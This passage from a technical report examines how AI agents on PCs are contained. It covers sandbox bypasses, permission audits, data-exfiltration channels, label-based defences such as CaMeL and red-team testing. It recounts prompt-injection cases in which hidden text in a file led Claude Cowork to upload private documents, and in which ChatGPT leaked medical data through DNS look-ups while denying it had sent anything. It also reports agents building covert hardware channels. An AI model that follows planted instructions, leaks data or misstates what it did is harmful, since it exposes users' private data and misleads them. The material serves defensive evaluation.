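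It is also unclear whether Microsoft would pay a bounty for an MXC break-out. Its criteria rule out both updates and bounties for UAC bypasses. But it offered bounties for Administrator Protection while the feature was still in preview, according to *Evolving the Windows User Model* (spoofy, 2025), a post by a member of the Microsoft team that reviewed the feature.

A vendor's promise to fix bypasses can affect whether researchers look for them and report them. Because UAC is not a security boundary, Microsoft has no commitment to fix bypasses of it. A public collection lists 81 of them, and Google Project Zero reports that some still work on the latest version of Windows 11. Forshaw had known for years about the behaviour behind one of his nine bypasses but saw no point in reporting it while UAC was not a boundary. He usually avoids studying Windows features in preview, because Microsoft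 may remove the code and does not publish security bulletins for flaws it fixes before release. He made an exception for Administrator Protection after Microsoft asked for his help and assured him that it would fix what he found.

If other researchers think the same way, a lack of published break-outs from MXC's preview is weak evidence that there were none. Microsoft said it welcomed researchers' help, but it had also told them that the containers were not security boundaries.

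Microsoft can treat a feature as a boundary without adding it to the list. Administrator Protection isn't listed either, yet Mondoo's *Windows Administrator Protection Secure Feature Bypass Vulnerability* records a bypass of it as a security vulnerability with a severity of 7.8. Even when Microsoft commits to repairing a flaw, its first fix may not work. Neowin's *Google exposes Windows 11 security flaw after Microsoft fails to patch it* describes another Administrator Protection flaw, which Project Zero made public after Microsoft's fix was found to be incomplete.

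The containment promise is weakest for files that the user's own programs trust. An agent can save a harmful file in a permitted folder, and another program can then open it with the user's access, without either one crossing a boundary. Windows can mark files from the internet so that programs treat them with more caution, but Microsoft classes this as an extra layer of defence and doesn't normally fix bypasses with security updates. The program that saves a file has to add the mark, so a file that an agent writes may not have one.

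### How much do measurement, fuzzing, review and proof show?

Vendors can support premise 3 with several kinds of evidence, which differ in the flaws they are able to reveal.

*Measuring the attack surface* means counting the places where an attacker could interact with more privileged code. For Administrator Protection, spoofy reports that removing silent elevation closed off roughly 92 system interfaces, 23 applications and 11 opportunities to replace a program's library with malicious code. Fewer entry points leave fewer places for a flaw, and the count is easy to repeat after an update. But the count can't show that the remaining code is sound, and a flaw in one remaining service can be enough for an attacker.

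The same review tried 79 known UAC bypasses and found that Administrator Protection fully or partly stopped 78 of them. Forshaw found his nine bypasses by searching the same feature in preview. Some relied on techniques that were already public, which suggests that the set of 79 was incomplete or that a partial defence was not enough. Google Project Zero concludes that more rigorous testing during development would have caught many of the older problems. Microsoft's figure was accurate for the 79 bypasses tested but poorly predicted what a determined expert would find.

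*Fuzzing* means sending a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and watching for crashes. It is good at finding memory-handling errors, a common cause of kernel break-outs. If *n* independent random inputs cause no failure, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in *n* inputs of that kind would cause one. After ten million clean tests, the limit is about 3 in ten million. But an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. If exactly one 64-bit number triggers a flaw, ten million random guesses have less than one chance in a trillion of finding it. Modern fuzzers improve on random guessing by favouring inputs that reach new parts of the code.

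Fuzzing is much less useful against confused deputies, because a service doesn't crash when it opens the wrong file for a program that should not have been able to request it. The service is operating normally, so a fuzzer would need an explicit rule for recognising that the result was forbidden.

*Source review* can find such mistakes because a reader can ask what each check assumes. For example, Holmwood's reading of MXC's preview code showed that programs could ignore the proxy, without any attack. But reviewers usually read one component at a time, and they could have approved each of the five Windows behaviours that one of Forshaw's bypasses depended on. One of the five was a security measure that Microsoft had added to stop a different attack. Google Project Zero says it is hard to point to a specific bug, and Forshaw doubts that he would have found the problem without already knowing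 about one of the behaviours.

*Proof* covers every input and combination of behaviours within its model, so it can rule out flaws that no tester has thought of. As with seL4, it can't rule out flaws outside that model. In the reported attack on Cowork, the agent reached the Mac's files through a shared connection that the designers had provided, so proving the hypervisor correct would not have stopped the attack.

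## Do the agent's permissions match its task?

In the reported attack on Claude Cowork, the user had connected only one folder, but the agent reached files across the Mac because its virtual machine was connected to all of them. Premise 2 of the containment argument, that an agent's permissions are no wider than its task, was therefore false before the attack began. A reviewer can test this premise with a permission audit, which compares what an agent can do with what its task requires.

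### How a permission audit works

The audit has five steps:

1. *List the agent's effective access.* This means everything the agent can open, change, start or contact, however it came by the permission. On Windows, an account can use whatever its groups can use, and a folder's permissions usually pass down to everything inside it. Connectors and installed programs lengthen the list, because they may reach data that the agent can't open directly.
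2. *List what the task needs.* Each entry should specify an operation as well as a resource, since a task that reads a bank statement rarely needs to change it.
3. *Examine the difference.* If *G* is the set of operations the agent can perform and *N* is the set it needs, the excess is everything in *G* that is not in *N*. The reviewer removes each excess permission or records a reason for keeping it.
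4. *Attempt forbidden operations.* The reviewer runs code under the agent's identity, inside its container, and checks that Windows refuses.
5. *Repeat after each change.* A Windows update, a new connector or a program that the owner installs for the whole household can all alter the agent's access.

Working out which permissions a task needs is the hardest step. Removing permissions one at a time to see whether the task still succeeds can give misleading results. If two permissions both give access to the same file, the task will succeed without either one but fail without both. The reviewer therefore has to leave each unneeded permission off while testing the next. An agent may also take different steps each time it runs. If it needs a folder in one run out of twenty, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten test runs will all succeed without it.

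Testers can attribute the failure of a forbidden request to the policy only if a similar permitted request succeeds, because a misspelt file name also produces an error. Microsoft built a small version of these forbidden-request tests into MXC. Holmwood found a program in the preview code that runs inside a container and checks that operations such as reading the clipboard fail when the policy forbids them.

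### Auditing the Windows preview

Consider again the agent that sorts the Downloads folder and files an electricity invoice in Documents. The table compares the access that Microsoft documented for its agent workspace preview with what this task needs:

| Source of access | What the preview allows | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Personal folders | Reading and writing in all six, once the user consents | Downloads, and one folder inside Documents |
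| Folders open to all authenticated users | Whatever those folders permit, including public user profiles | Nothing |
| Installed programs | Every program installed for all users, by default | Perhaps a PDF reader |
| Connectors registered with Windows | Those the user has permitted, inside the workspace | Nothing |
| Duration | With "Allow Always", until the user changes the setting | A few minutes |

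The preview fell short of Microsoft's aim of specific, time-limited privileges, because one choice covered six folders and "Allow Always" had no end date. Microsoft's principles also limit an agent's access to sensitive information, such as credit card data, to specific contexts the user has authorised. A folder permission can't enforce that limit, because it gives the agent the same access to a list of card numbers in Documents as to any other file there.

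An auditor also has to check where the six folders are. Microsoft notes that users may have redirected them. If a cloud service synchronises the Documents folder, a file the agent overwrites on one PC may also change on the owner's other devices.

Owners could reduce this access by installing a program for particular users instead of everyone. Each agent also had its own permissions, so allowing one agent did not allow the others. But before preview build 26100.7344, Microsoft's documented way to limit access to the six folders was to turn off the whole agentic setting.

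It is unclear how much of this applies to current builds. Microsoft's support page still described the six-folder grant in June 2026, but the last dated change to the page was on 5 December 2025. Microsoft promised more granular controls before general availability but does not appear to have published a later description of the grant. MXC has no fixed set of folders. One agent might receive a single subfolder and another all of Documents, so a reviewer has to audit each agent separately.

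### Twelve files out of 40,000

Suppose a user asks an agent to add up twelve monthly electricity bills, and the agent has access to folders that hold 40,000 files. The task needs only 12 of those files, or 0.03%, so nearly all of the agent's access is unnecessary.

This count gives a rough idea of exposure. If one file in 10,000 contained something that could seriously harm the user, and such files were scattered at random, the chance of finding at least one would be about 0.12% among the twelve bills and about 98% among the 40,000 files. The count is easy to repeat, so a reviewer can see whether an update has widened the agent's access.

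However, this count gives every file the same weight. If the user restricts the agent to Documents, which holds 6,000 of the files, the excess falls by 85%, but most of the files the agent can no longer access are photographs and music. If Documents contains a spreadsheet with all the household's passwords, an attacker who controls the agent can still read it.

A reviewer could weight the files by the harm they might cause. If an ordinary file scores 1 and the password spreadsheet scores 100,000, the excess totals 139,987. Removing 34,000 ordinary files reduces that total by 24%, while moving the spreadsheet reduces it by 71%. The weights are guesses, but even rough ones are enough to identify which file to move first.

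File counts have other limitations. They don't distinguish reading from deleting, and they leave out programs in which the agent might find a signed-in account. They also cover only the files that exist at the time of the count, while an agent with permanent access to Documents can read files added later, such as next year's tax return.

### The policy as written and the access as granted

A reviewer who reads only an agent's policy file may overestimate or underestimate the agent's access. Holmwood found an example in the preview code for MXC's session containers. When Windows shared a folder listed in the policy with the agent's account, it also shared everything inside that folder. A policy that listed the top level of the C: drive could therefore have given the agent access throughout the drive, including Windows' own files and other people's profiles.

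Microsoft's developers added a filter that they called an "emergency mitigation". Before MXC sent the list of folders to Windows, the filter dropped any request for the top level of a drive, the Windows folder, the folder containing all user profiles, or the main folders for installed programs and their shared data.

The filter dropped these requests silently, so a policy could list a folder that the agent never received access to. For ordinary folders, the policy could instead make the agent's access look smaller than it was. A one-line entry for Documents covers every subfolder, including ones the owner created after the developer wrote the policy.

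The filter also compared only the text of each path, but Windows accepts several names for some folders, and a link can make one path lead somewhere else. The developers listed cases that the filter would miss and noted that a caller would have to seek them out. The filter is therefore reasonable protection against a developer's mistake, but weaker against an attacker who has taken over the runtime that supplies the policy, because such an attacker would look for those cases.

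Microsoft's *RedirectionGuard* (2025) explains that attackers have gained extra privileges elsewhere in Windows by getting services to follow redirected paths. It introduces a Windows 11 defence that blocks unsafe redirections, but a reviewer would still need to test whether that defence applies when MXC shares a folder.

The developers intended to delete the filter once Windows could grant narrower permissions. MXC's session containers have since reached general release, but Microsoft does not appear to have said whether it has changed Windows or kept the filter. A reviewer could check a particular build by requesting access to a top-level folder on a test PC and recording what the agent's account can then open. The same test on an ordinary folder would show how far permission for that folder extends.

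### MXC's three modes

Developers often don't know in advance which files and services an agent will use. MXC therefore offers two modes that record forbidden operations, in addition to enforcement mode, which only blocks them. Learning mode still blocks the operations it records, while permissive mode lets them through. Clubic notes that other Windows protections still apply in permissive mode.

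In learning mode, an agent may give up or try something else after it is first refused access, so the developer may have to widen the policy and run the task several times. Permissive mode can show everything the agent uses in one run, but it does not contain the agent. MXC produces reports from either mode only for process containers on Windows, so developers who choose session containers need another way to observe what an agent uses.

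The stable version also has an audit option, according to dsebastien, which records what a trusted tool uses and drafts a policy from the record. The option switches the sandbox off while recording, and Microsoft warns developers never to use it on untrusted code. That warning is difficult to follow with an agent, because even if a developer trusts the agent's program, its behaviour depends on the documents it reads. A careful developer would record only tasks that use documents prepared for the test.

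### What a learned policy can preserve

A record of what an agent did may include more than it needed to do. An agent looking for twelve bills might open every PDF in Documents to check the dates, although a search by file name might have been enough. A policy based on that run would allow access to all those PDFs, or perhaps to all of Documents. The next audit would find that the agent uses everything it has permission to use.

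Learned policies also tend to grow. If a developer allows whatever the agent used in any recorded run, each new run can add permissions but none can remove them. After 100 tasks that each use twelve files no other task uses, the policy allows 1,200 files, and each task runs with access to 1,188 files it doesn't need. An assistant that does many unrelated jobs could eventually get access to nearly all of its user's files, each allowed because some earlier task used it.

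An attack during recording could make this worse. If hidden text in an invoice leads the agent to try to open a tax return, learning mode blocks the attempt and adds it to the report, where it looks like a request for a permission the agent needs. A developer who approves every blocked request would give the attacker access to the tax return.

Developers can reduce these risks by treating the record as a set of suggestions. Someone has to explain why the task needs each entry, then remove the doubtful ones and run the task again. Exame similarly says that when companies use MXC, Windows can enforce a rule, but people still have to decide what it should be.

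### When a policy is too narrow

A policy can also be too strict for the agent to do its job. The user may then turn containment off or give the agent permanent access to everything, which could leave the PC less protected than it would be under a looser policy.

Suppose a policy allows access to only the twelve bills, but it breaks so many tasks that 5% of users give the agent access to all 40,000 files. The average user's agent can then reach about 2,011 files (0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × 40,000). If a second policy allows 300 files and only 0.5% of users switch to full access, the average is about 499 files, a quarter as many. These percentages are invented, and Microsoft does not appear to have published figures on how often people turn MXC off or widen its policies. Without those figures, a vendor can't show that its strictest policy gives users the most protection in practice.

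An average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed among users. Under the first policy, 95% of users are very well protected, while the rest have no useful limit on the agent's access to their files. The top claim of the containment argument applies to specified configurations, so the vendor would have to exclude the PCs with full access from the claim or argue separately that their users accept the risk.

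One compromise is to give an agent access to a folder but deny it some of the subfolders. Denied folders are among the recent changes to MXC that dsebastien lists, and they could let an agent use Documents without being able to open the folder of tax returns inside it. But whoever writes the policy has to know where the sensitive files are. In a household, the owner usually knows this, but a developer who has never seen the PC writes the policy.

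Another option is to widen access only when the agent needs it. In a Hacker News discussion that dsebastien summarises, one commenter wanted a sandbox that starts with minimal access and lists blocked requests on a dashboard, where the user can approve them later without holding up the agent. The user wouldn't have to grant full access or none, but each approval should cover only one task. Otherwise permissions would accumulate, as they do in a learned policy.

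### Permissions that end with the task

Some recent designs give an agent new permissions for each task. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that separates an agent's general permissions from the limits of its current job. A general permission, which Zhang calls a capability, specifies a resource and what the agent may do with it. It can have an expiry date or a maximum number of uses. For each task, the software that launches the agent can limit what the agent may do, whatever capabilities it holds.

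An operation has to pass several checks at once. In simplified form:

*allowed* = *capability* ∧ *within the task's ceiling* ∧ *approved by rule or person* ∧ *within budget*

The symbol ∧ means "and", so failing any one check blocks the operation. Suppose the agent has a capability to read all of Documents, but the ceiling for the current task covers only the twelve bills. If an attacker directs it to the tax return, the capability check passes and the ceiling check fails. Clicking "approve" can't make up for a missing capability. If the agent starts a helper, the helper receives the same ceiling or a lower one. The agent can add tools without gaining access to more of the user's existing files.

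In Zhang's tests of the full runtime, all 33 tasks succeeded. There were no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals, each out of 119 cases. If those cases had been a random sample of real use, the true rate of each kind of error would probably be below about 2.5%, but Zhang designed the tests, and an attacker would look for cases they left out. The evaluation with real AI models consisted of 42 runs, and Zhang doesn't present its results as general rates. Zhang also doesn't claim that the runtime provides the kind of sandboxing that an operating system kernel can. For example, a connector that runs as an ordinary program on the PC has the rights of the account that started it.

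An audit would also have to check how the limits are written. In Zhang's current format, an empty list of permitted effects blocks all effects, but leaving the list out adds no restriction. A developer who forgets one line could therefore omit a limit that a reviewer expects to find.

MXC can provide part of this design for files, because a runtime can write a new policy for every command. But someone has to identify the twelve bills before the agent starts. If the agent searches for them itself, it needs wider access during the search, and hostile text in one of the files could influence which files it requests next. The user could choose the files instead. Sandboxed Mac apps already work this way. When a person picks a file in the system's Open window, macOS gives the app access to that file. This is practical for twelve bills, but it is tedious for a task that involves hundreds of files,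 and it doesn't help when the task is to find a lost file.

The reviewer should separately test whether the agent's permissions expire, by trying the same operations again after the task ends, both from the agent's account and from any process it has left running. In an official preview, Microsoft listed a known issue in which some company PCs kept profiles for agent accounts after the user had closed the agent. A leftover profile is a reason to check whether the agent kept its access, though it does not prove that it did.

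Microsoft has announced task-based permissions for companies, called Dynamic Permissions. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026), they will give an agent the authority it needs for an approved task, then reduce or withdraw it when the task changes or ends. The agent can't receive authority its user lacks, and actions with serious consequences can require a person's approval. The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* reports that the permissions will also depend on the agent's current risk, which Microsoft's security system estimates from activity across the company's devices and services.

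These permissions would be harder to audit than a fixed policy, because identical requests made an hour apart could receive different answers. A reviewer could assume the agent has the most access that company policy ever allows, and count further reductions only if the vendor supplies evidence that they happen reliably.

Microsoft announced the feature on 19 October 2026 as part of its business products. In November it published *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune*, for IT staff who match an agent's controls to its approved use on the devices they manage. Microsoft does not appear to have announced an equivalent of Dynamic Permissions for home users. On a home PC, how narrow an agent's permissions are still depends mainly on the policy its developer wrote and the folders the PC's owner agreed to share.

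## Can private data leave through channels the agent is allowed to use?

An agent can leak data even if it has only the permissions its task needs. Suppose a user asks an agent to read the year's invoices, enter the deductible ones on a tax form and email the form to an accountant. The task requires access to the user's tax records, invoices written by strangers, and email, so an audit would find no unnecessary permissions. If one invoice contains hidden instructions, the agent may also email the form to a fraudster. The sandbox would still be intact, but premise 4 of the containment argument, that data the agent is allowed to read cannot leave by an unauthorised route, would be false.

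An agent is vulnerable to data theft if it can read private data, is exposed to text written by an attacker, and can communicate with the outside world. Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, but many tasks people want to delegate require all three. A vendor therefore has to examine every channel it leaves open through which data could leave.

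### Approved services that accept data from anyone

The simplest way to leak private data is to upload it directly to a server the attacker owns. A sandbox that blocks the network, or allows only listed destinations, should stop this. But if the list includes a service that anyone can join, the attacker can open an account there to receive the data.

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated an attack on it. The victim connected a folder of property documents, then uploaded a Word file that was disguised as a skill and contained instructions hidden in white 1-point text. When the victim asked for an analysis, the agent used the attacker's own Anthropic access key to upload a loan estimate that contained financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers. Cowork did not ask for approval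 at any point.

That demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test, PromptArmor got Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injection better, to leak customer records through the same channel. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had described the channel in *Claude Pirate*, published on Embrace The Red, before Cowork existed. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged his report but did not fix the problem.

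Anthropic now treats approving a domain as granting access to every function reachable through it. The session-token check Anthropic added has to run inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from a request by any other program.

Anthropic could make this fix because it runs the service and issues the tokens. A developer whose agent uses another company's storage or code-hosting site may be unable to limit requests to the user's own account. Docker warns developers that a long list of allowed destinations is closer to allowing everything than it looks, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃”*.

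### How Docker Sandboxes sent keys to the wrong server

Some vendors keep the most valuable secrets out of the sandbox. Docker Sandboxes, for example, runs coding agents in small virtual machines. PCQuest explains that a proxy on the host signs the agent in to outside services, so the virtual machine never has to store the developer's real access keys. This lets code in the sandbox use a key without being able to copy it.

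A flaw in this arrangement could give an attacker the keys. Docker Sandboxes lets developers install third-party packages for agents, called kits. When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded which domains could receive the key. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* reports that on later runs, Docker checked only that the developer had approved the service, such as OpenAI or GitHub, and ignored where the request was going. A malicious update to the kit could therefore direct requests to the attacker's server, and Docker's proxy would send the real key there without asking the developer again.

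SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the flaw affected 13 services. It was present from version 0.43.0 until Docker released version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. The new version enforces the approved destinations and treats an approval without a destination as missing. A researcher at the security company Endor Labs found the flaw and demonstrated it with a test key for Anthropic's services. PCQuest notes that the findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

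The attack worked without escaping the virtual machine. The proxy was a confused deputy, because it had the authority to attach the key and attached it for a kit that should not have received it. The developer was unlikely to notice, because Docker's log recorded an ordinary permitted connection and did not show that the proxy had added a key.

Even when such a proxy works correctly, a compromised agent can misuse a key while it is running. Docker Sandboxes lets code inside the sandbox sign in with the developer's SSH keys, which give access to remote computers and code repositories. According to @IT, the code can use these keys but cannot take them away.

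### Data hidden in an address

An agent can send out data without uploading a file. It can put a long string of data in the address of a web page it requests, and whoever runs the site can read it. The look-up before the request can leak data too. To find a site's numerical address, a computer queries the Domain Name System (DNS), and the query may travel to a server that the domain's owner controls. If an agent looks up a name that begins with an encoded piece of a tax return, the owner receives that piece, even if a firewall then blocks the connection.

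Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes such a leak from the environment in which ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had described that environment as unable to make direct outbound requests. Direct connections failed, but look-ups still worked. In one demonstration, a user uploaded laboratory results to a customised "personal doctor" version of ChatGPT, and the attacker's server received the patient's identity and the model's medical assessment. The user saw no warning, and ChatGPT denied sending the data anywhere. OpenAI told the researchers that it had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

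Docker Sandboxes had the same weakness. OSV's *Docker Sandboxes network egress allowlist bypass via unfiltered DNS resolution* (2026) explains that Docker applied its list of approved destinations to web traffic but not to DNS look-ups, which it forwarded for any domain name. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) lists the affected versions as 0.13.0 up to but not including 0.33.0. Two companies blocked connections but not the look-ups that precede them, so an evaluator has reason to test look-ups separately in any sandbox.

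### Exits that belong to other programs

An agent with no network connection can still send data out through another program. Many people keep their documents in a folder that a cloud service synchronises. If the agent writes a file there, the synchronisation program uploads it. That program runs outside the agent's container, so the container's firewall rules do not affect it. If the user shares the folder with a sports club, every member with access receives the file. This risk is narrower than that of an open network connection, because the attacker needs access to the shared folder.

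An agent's network limits may also not cover all of its own tools. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that Cowork's web search and web fetch tools bypass its network controls entirely. The limitation is documented, but the organisation thinks users can easily miss it.

Messages are harder to restrict because sending them is often part of the task. If an agent writes only to one accountant, a developer can allow that address and block the rest. A general assistant needs a looser rule, such as allowing replies to anyone who has written to the user. That rule would also allow replies to the fraudster who emailed the invoice. A limit on email alone would still let the agent send text to other people through calendar invitations and comments on shared documents.

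### Covert channels through shared hardware

A covert channel carries data through something not designed for communication. In Lampson's example, a program varies how heavily it uses the machine. It might keep the processor busy for a moment to signal a 1 and idle to signal a 0, while a second program reads the signal by timing its own work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents passed secrets between separate virtual machines through shared hardware when testers asked them to, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*.

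On a home PC, the attacker needs a second program to receive the signal and pass it on. Malware in the user's session could do this, but it could usually read the user's files directly. The signal would be more useful to a hostile web page, which can run code and measure time but cannot open those files. Browser makers have made timers less precise since 2018, which makes such channels slower and less reliable.

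Agents on shared servers run beside other customers' programs, and data can sometimes pass between them without any signalling. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a flaw in Cloudflare Containers let a customer read data that other customers' containers had left on the same server's disk. The flaw also affected Cloudflare's service for running code written by AI agents. An attacker could not choose whose data to read, and Cloudflare has fixed the flaw.

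### How much can leave, and how quickly?

A slow channel can be harmless for one kind of data and disastrous for another, because a secret of *n* bits takes *n*/*C* seconds to leave through a channel that carries *C* bits a second. The table compares a covert channel that carries one bit a second with a leak through DNS look-ups. A domain name can have up to 253 characters. If 200 of them carry five bits each, one look-up carries 1,000 bits, and ten look-ups a second carry 10,000 bits a second.

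| Secret | Size in bits | At one bit a second | Through ten look-ups a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-digit identity number | 30 | 30 seconds | One look-up |
| Encryption key | 256 | About four minutes | One look-up |
| 500-character summary of a tax return | 4,000 | About 67 minutes | Less than a second |
| Ten megabytes of documents | 80 million | About two and a half years | About two hours and 13 minutes |

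Limiting a channel to one bit a second protects a photograph collection but not a password. An agent also makes a slow channel more useful to an attacker, because the model can read a long document and send only the valuable part. Check Point Research makes this point about its medical example, in which the attacker wanted only the name and the conclusion.

Noise slows a channel without closing it. Suppose one received bit in ten is wrong, at random. Claude Shannon's theory of communication gives the share of the channel that remains usable:

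*capacity per bit sent* = 1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

Here *e* is the error rate. When *e* is 0.1, the capacity is about 0.53, so sending the 256-bit key takes at least eight minutes instead of four.

An agent restricted to fixed web addresses can still leak private data. If it can fetch any of 1,024 pages and an attacker can see which one it fetches, each request can convey log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The agent can therefore reveal a 256-bit key in 26 requests without writing any text of its own.

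Short-lived keys offer some protection. If data leaks at one bit a second, an access token that expires after a minute can leak at most 60 bits while it is valid. If the token has 256 random bits, the attacker still has far too many possibilities to guess. A vendor can combine such measures into a claim about how much data could escape in a given time, which is easier to support than a claim that no channel exists.

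### Designing an exfiltration test

A tester first plants a different long random string in each file the agent is allowed to read, so that the tester can tell which file a leaked string came from. A random 128-bit string is so unlikely to appear by chance that a single copy in the wrong place establishes a leak.

The tester then takes the model's place, with access to the agent's code, its policy and its network settings, and runs scripts under the agent's identity. If the tester instead asked the model to leak a file and nothing left, the result would not show whether the boundary had held or the model had declined. The scripts should try each kind of channel:

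| Channel | What the tester tries | Where the marker would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Direct upload | Connections to an unlisted server, including attempts that ignore the proxy | The tester's server |
| Approved service | Every function that accepts data, using the tester's own key | The tester's account with that service |
| Address | Web requests and look-ups with the marker encoded in the name | Records of the tester's web server and domain |
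| Synchronised folder | Writing the marker to every folder the agent may change | Another account that shares the folder |
| Message | Emails, invitations and comments to new recipients and to earlier correspondents | The tester's inbox |
| Shared hardware | Signalling a known random sequence through timing | A receiving program on the same machine |

The tester has to record all outgoing traffic somewhere the agent cannot alter, such as on a router or on the host running the virtual machine. Docker's credential flaw shows why the product's own log is not enough. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the tester also needs to decrypt it at a test proxy or inspect what arrives at the destination. Deliberately sending out a marker before the test confirms that the recording would catch a leak.

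Each approved service needs to be tested with two accounts, one for the user and one for the attacker. A test that used only the victim's key would have missed the Cowork attack. A service may also receive two keys at once. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists a flaw, dated October 2026, in which Docker's proxy could forward a key supplied with the request alongside the key the proxy added.

The tester should measure whether any marker reaches each destination, how much data arrives, and how fast. For a timing channel, the tester sends a known sequence and counts how many bits per second the receiver gets right. The vendor can then compare the channel's speed with the size of the secrets on the PC.

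The sandbox also has to be running. GitLab warns that some of its agent jobs can run without their sandbox if the system lacks the necessary privileges. These jobs still finish, with only a warning in the log. Administrators can now make such jobs fail instead. Restarts can cause similar gaps. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-12539 Detail*, Docker Sandboxes blocked ICMP, a protocol mainly for network diagnostics, when it created a network, but did not restore the block after Docker's background service restarted. A tester who checked only newly created sandboxes would have missed this.

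### What a clean result leaves open

A search for the marker may miss data that has left. If an agent compresses or encrypts the marker, or splits it across many requests, the original string won't appear in the recording. Testers can also check for encodings they know, but they may miss one that an attacker invents.

A tester can check for leaks without knowing how the agent might encode the data. The tester runs the same script twice, changing only the secret, and compares everything an unauthorised recipient could have seen. If the secret cannot influence that traffic, a property called noninterference, the two records should match. In practice, clocks, random numbers and network delays also make the records differ, so the tester needs many runs with each secret and a statistical comparison. The result still covers only the scripts that the tester ran.

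When testers plant decoy keys and wait for someone to use them, the length of the test also matters. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that two researchers at Stony Brook University published 300 software packages containing such keys. In the first batch, bots used more than half of the keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, within a minute. The OpenAI keys were used in small bursts, followed by several quiet weeks. About a month after the last package appeared, someone emptied an OpenAI account in less than a day. The researchers think that thieves check keys, then hold them for resale. Because the keys were public from the start, the experiment shows how thieves behave but doesn't test a sandbox. Still, it suggests that a tester who waits only a week for a decoy key to be used could miss a real theft.

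The agent can also delay sending data. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that hidden instructions can create a scheduled task in Cowork that may then send out files every night. An hour of recording in the afternoon would miss these transfers.

A clean result also does not cover what an authorised recipient does with the data. If the accountant's email account forwards everything to a fraudster, all the traffic from the user's PC still looks correct.

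### Labels that follow the data

File permissions limit what an agent can open, and network rules limit where it can connect, but neither controls which data may go to which destination. *Information-flow control* does this by labeling each piece of data and copying the label to anything made from that data.

In a simple version, every value *v* has a set of sources, *S*(*v*), and a set of people who may read it, *R*(*v*). When a program combines *a* and *b* to make *c*, the labels combine as follows:

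*S*(*c*) = *S*(*a*) ∪ *S*(*b*)

*R*(*c*) = *R*(*a*) ∩ *R*(*b*)

A value made from two others keeps the sources of both, and only people who may read both may read it. Suppose the accountant may read the user's tax records but isn't listed on the invoices' label. The agent can't email the accountant a form based on the records and the invoices until the user adds the accountant to that label. The rule would also stop the agent from sending the form to the fraudster.

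*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to agents in a system called CaMeL, which uses two models. A planning model receives the user's request but no untrusted documents, and writes a short program to carry out the task. A reading model extracts information from documents but can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software with no AI model, runs the program, tracks the labels and checks a policy before each tool call.

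For the tax form, the planning model might write a program that collects the invoices, uses the reading model to extract each amount, fills in the form and emails it to the accountant. Hidden text in an invoice could cause the reading model to return a false amount. But the planning model never receives that text, so the text can't add a second email to the program. If the program takes an email address from an invoice, the address's label shows its source, and the policy can block the message or refer it to the user.

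CaMeL therefore guarantees that untrusted text cannot add steps to the plan and that labelled data goes only where the policy allows. The guarantee depends on a correct interpreter, correct labels and a sensible policy, which somebody has to write. It does not ensure that the amounts on the form are correct. It also assumes the user's request is trustworthy. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the employee pasted the attacker's instructions in as a request. CaMeL's planning model might have included the theft in its program, and only the policy on credentials could then have stopped it.

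Labels can also miss data that leaks through a program's behaviour. Suppose a loop requests a web page n times, where n is a secret number. Anyone who counts the requests learns n, although no request contains it. CaMeL's stricter mode gives everything inside such a loop the label of the value that controls it. This prevents some leaks but blocks more legitimate actions, and timing can still reveal information.

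Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling email, banking and travel bookings. It completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. CaMeL is poorly suited to requests such as "do whatever this email asks", because the planning model can't plan the steps without reading the email.

More recent designs try to give the agent more freedom. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the model write each action as code, which a compiler checks before any of it runs. With an optional set of rules, the compiler also limits which files, connections and tools the code can use and where data can flow. Unlike CaMeL, LACUNA accounts for the possibility that an attacker controls the planning model. Such a model can still misuse anything the surrounding program makes available to it, but it can't access anything else.

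With a capable model, LACUNA completed 76.0% of 392 tasks in the τ²-bench benchmark, about the same as an ordinary agent. This suggests that checking code in advance need not prevent much useful work. The result provides little evidence about leaks because it measures completed tasks, and it can't be compared directly with CaMeL's 77%, which comes from a different benchmark. The optional data-flow rules might also reject more code than the basic checks do.

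Agent libOS, the runtime that caps each task's permissions, also labels data. In Zhang's design, the runtime identifies each recipient from a register that the model cannot edit. For some sensitive transfers, a person must approve a release that covers one payload and one recipient and expires after one use. Labels stay attached when an agent passes data to a helper, so the agent can't get around a restriction by asking the helper to send the file.

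These labels depend on the runtime, or on the compiler in LACUNA's case. Windows checks whether an agent may open a file but does not track the contents after the agent reads them. As Microsoft and others have described it so far, an MXC policy lists folders and network destinations but does not link particular files to particular recipients. A malicious add-on that took over the runtime could discard the labels, and the container would then allow any readable file to go to any approved destination.

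## How much does a red-team test prove?

Permission policies, containers and data labels can fail even when their designs look sound, so vendors also red-team them. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail before a real attacker does. A red team can try to hijack an agent's model with hostile text, or it can start with an agent it already controls and try to do harm outside the workspace.

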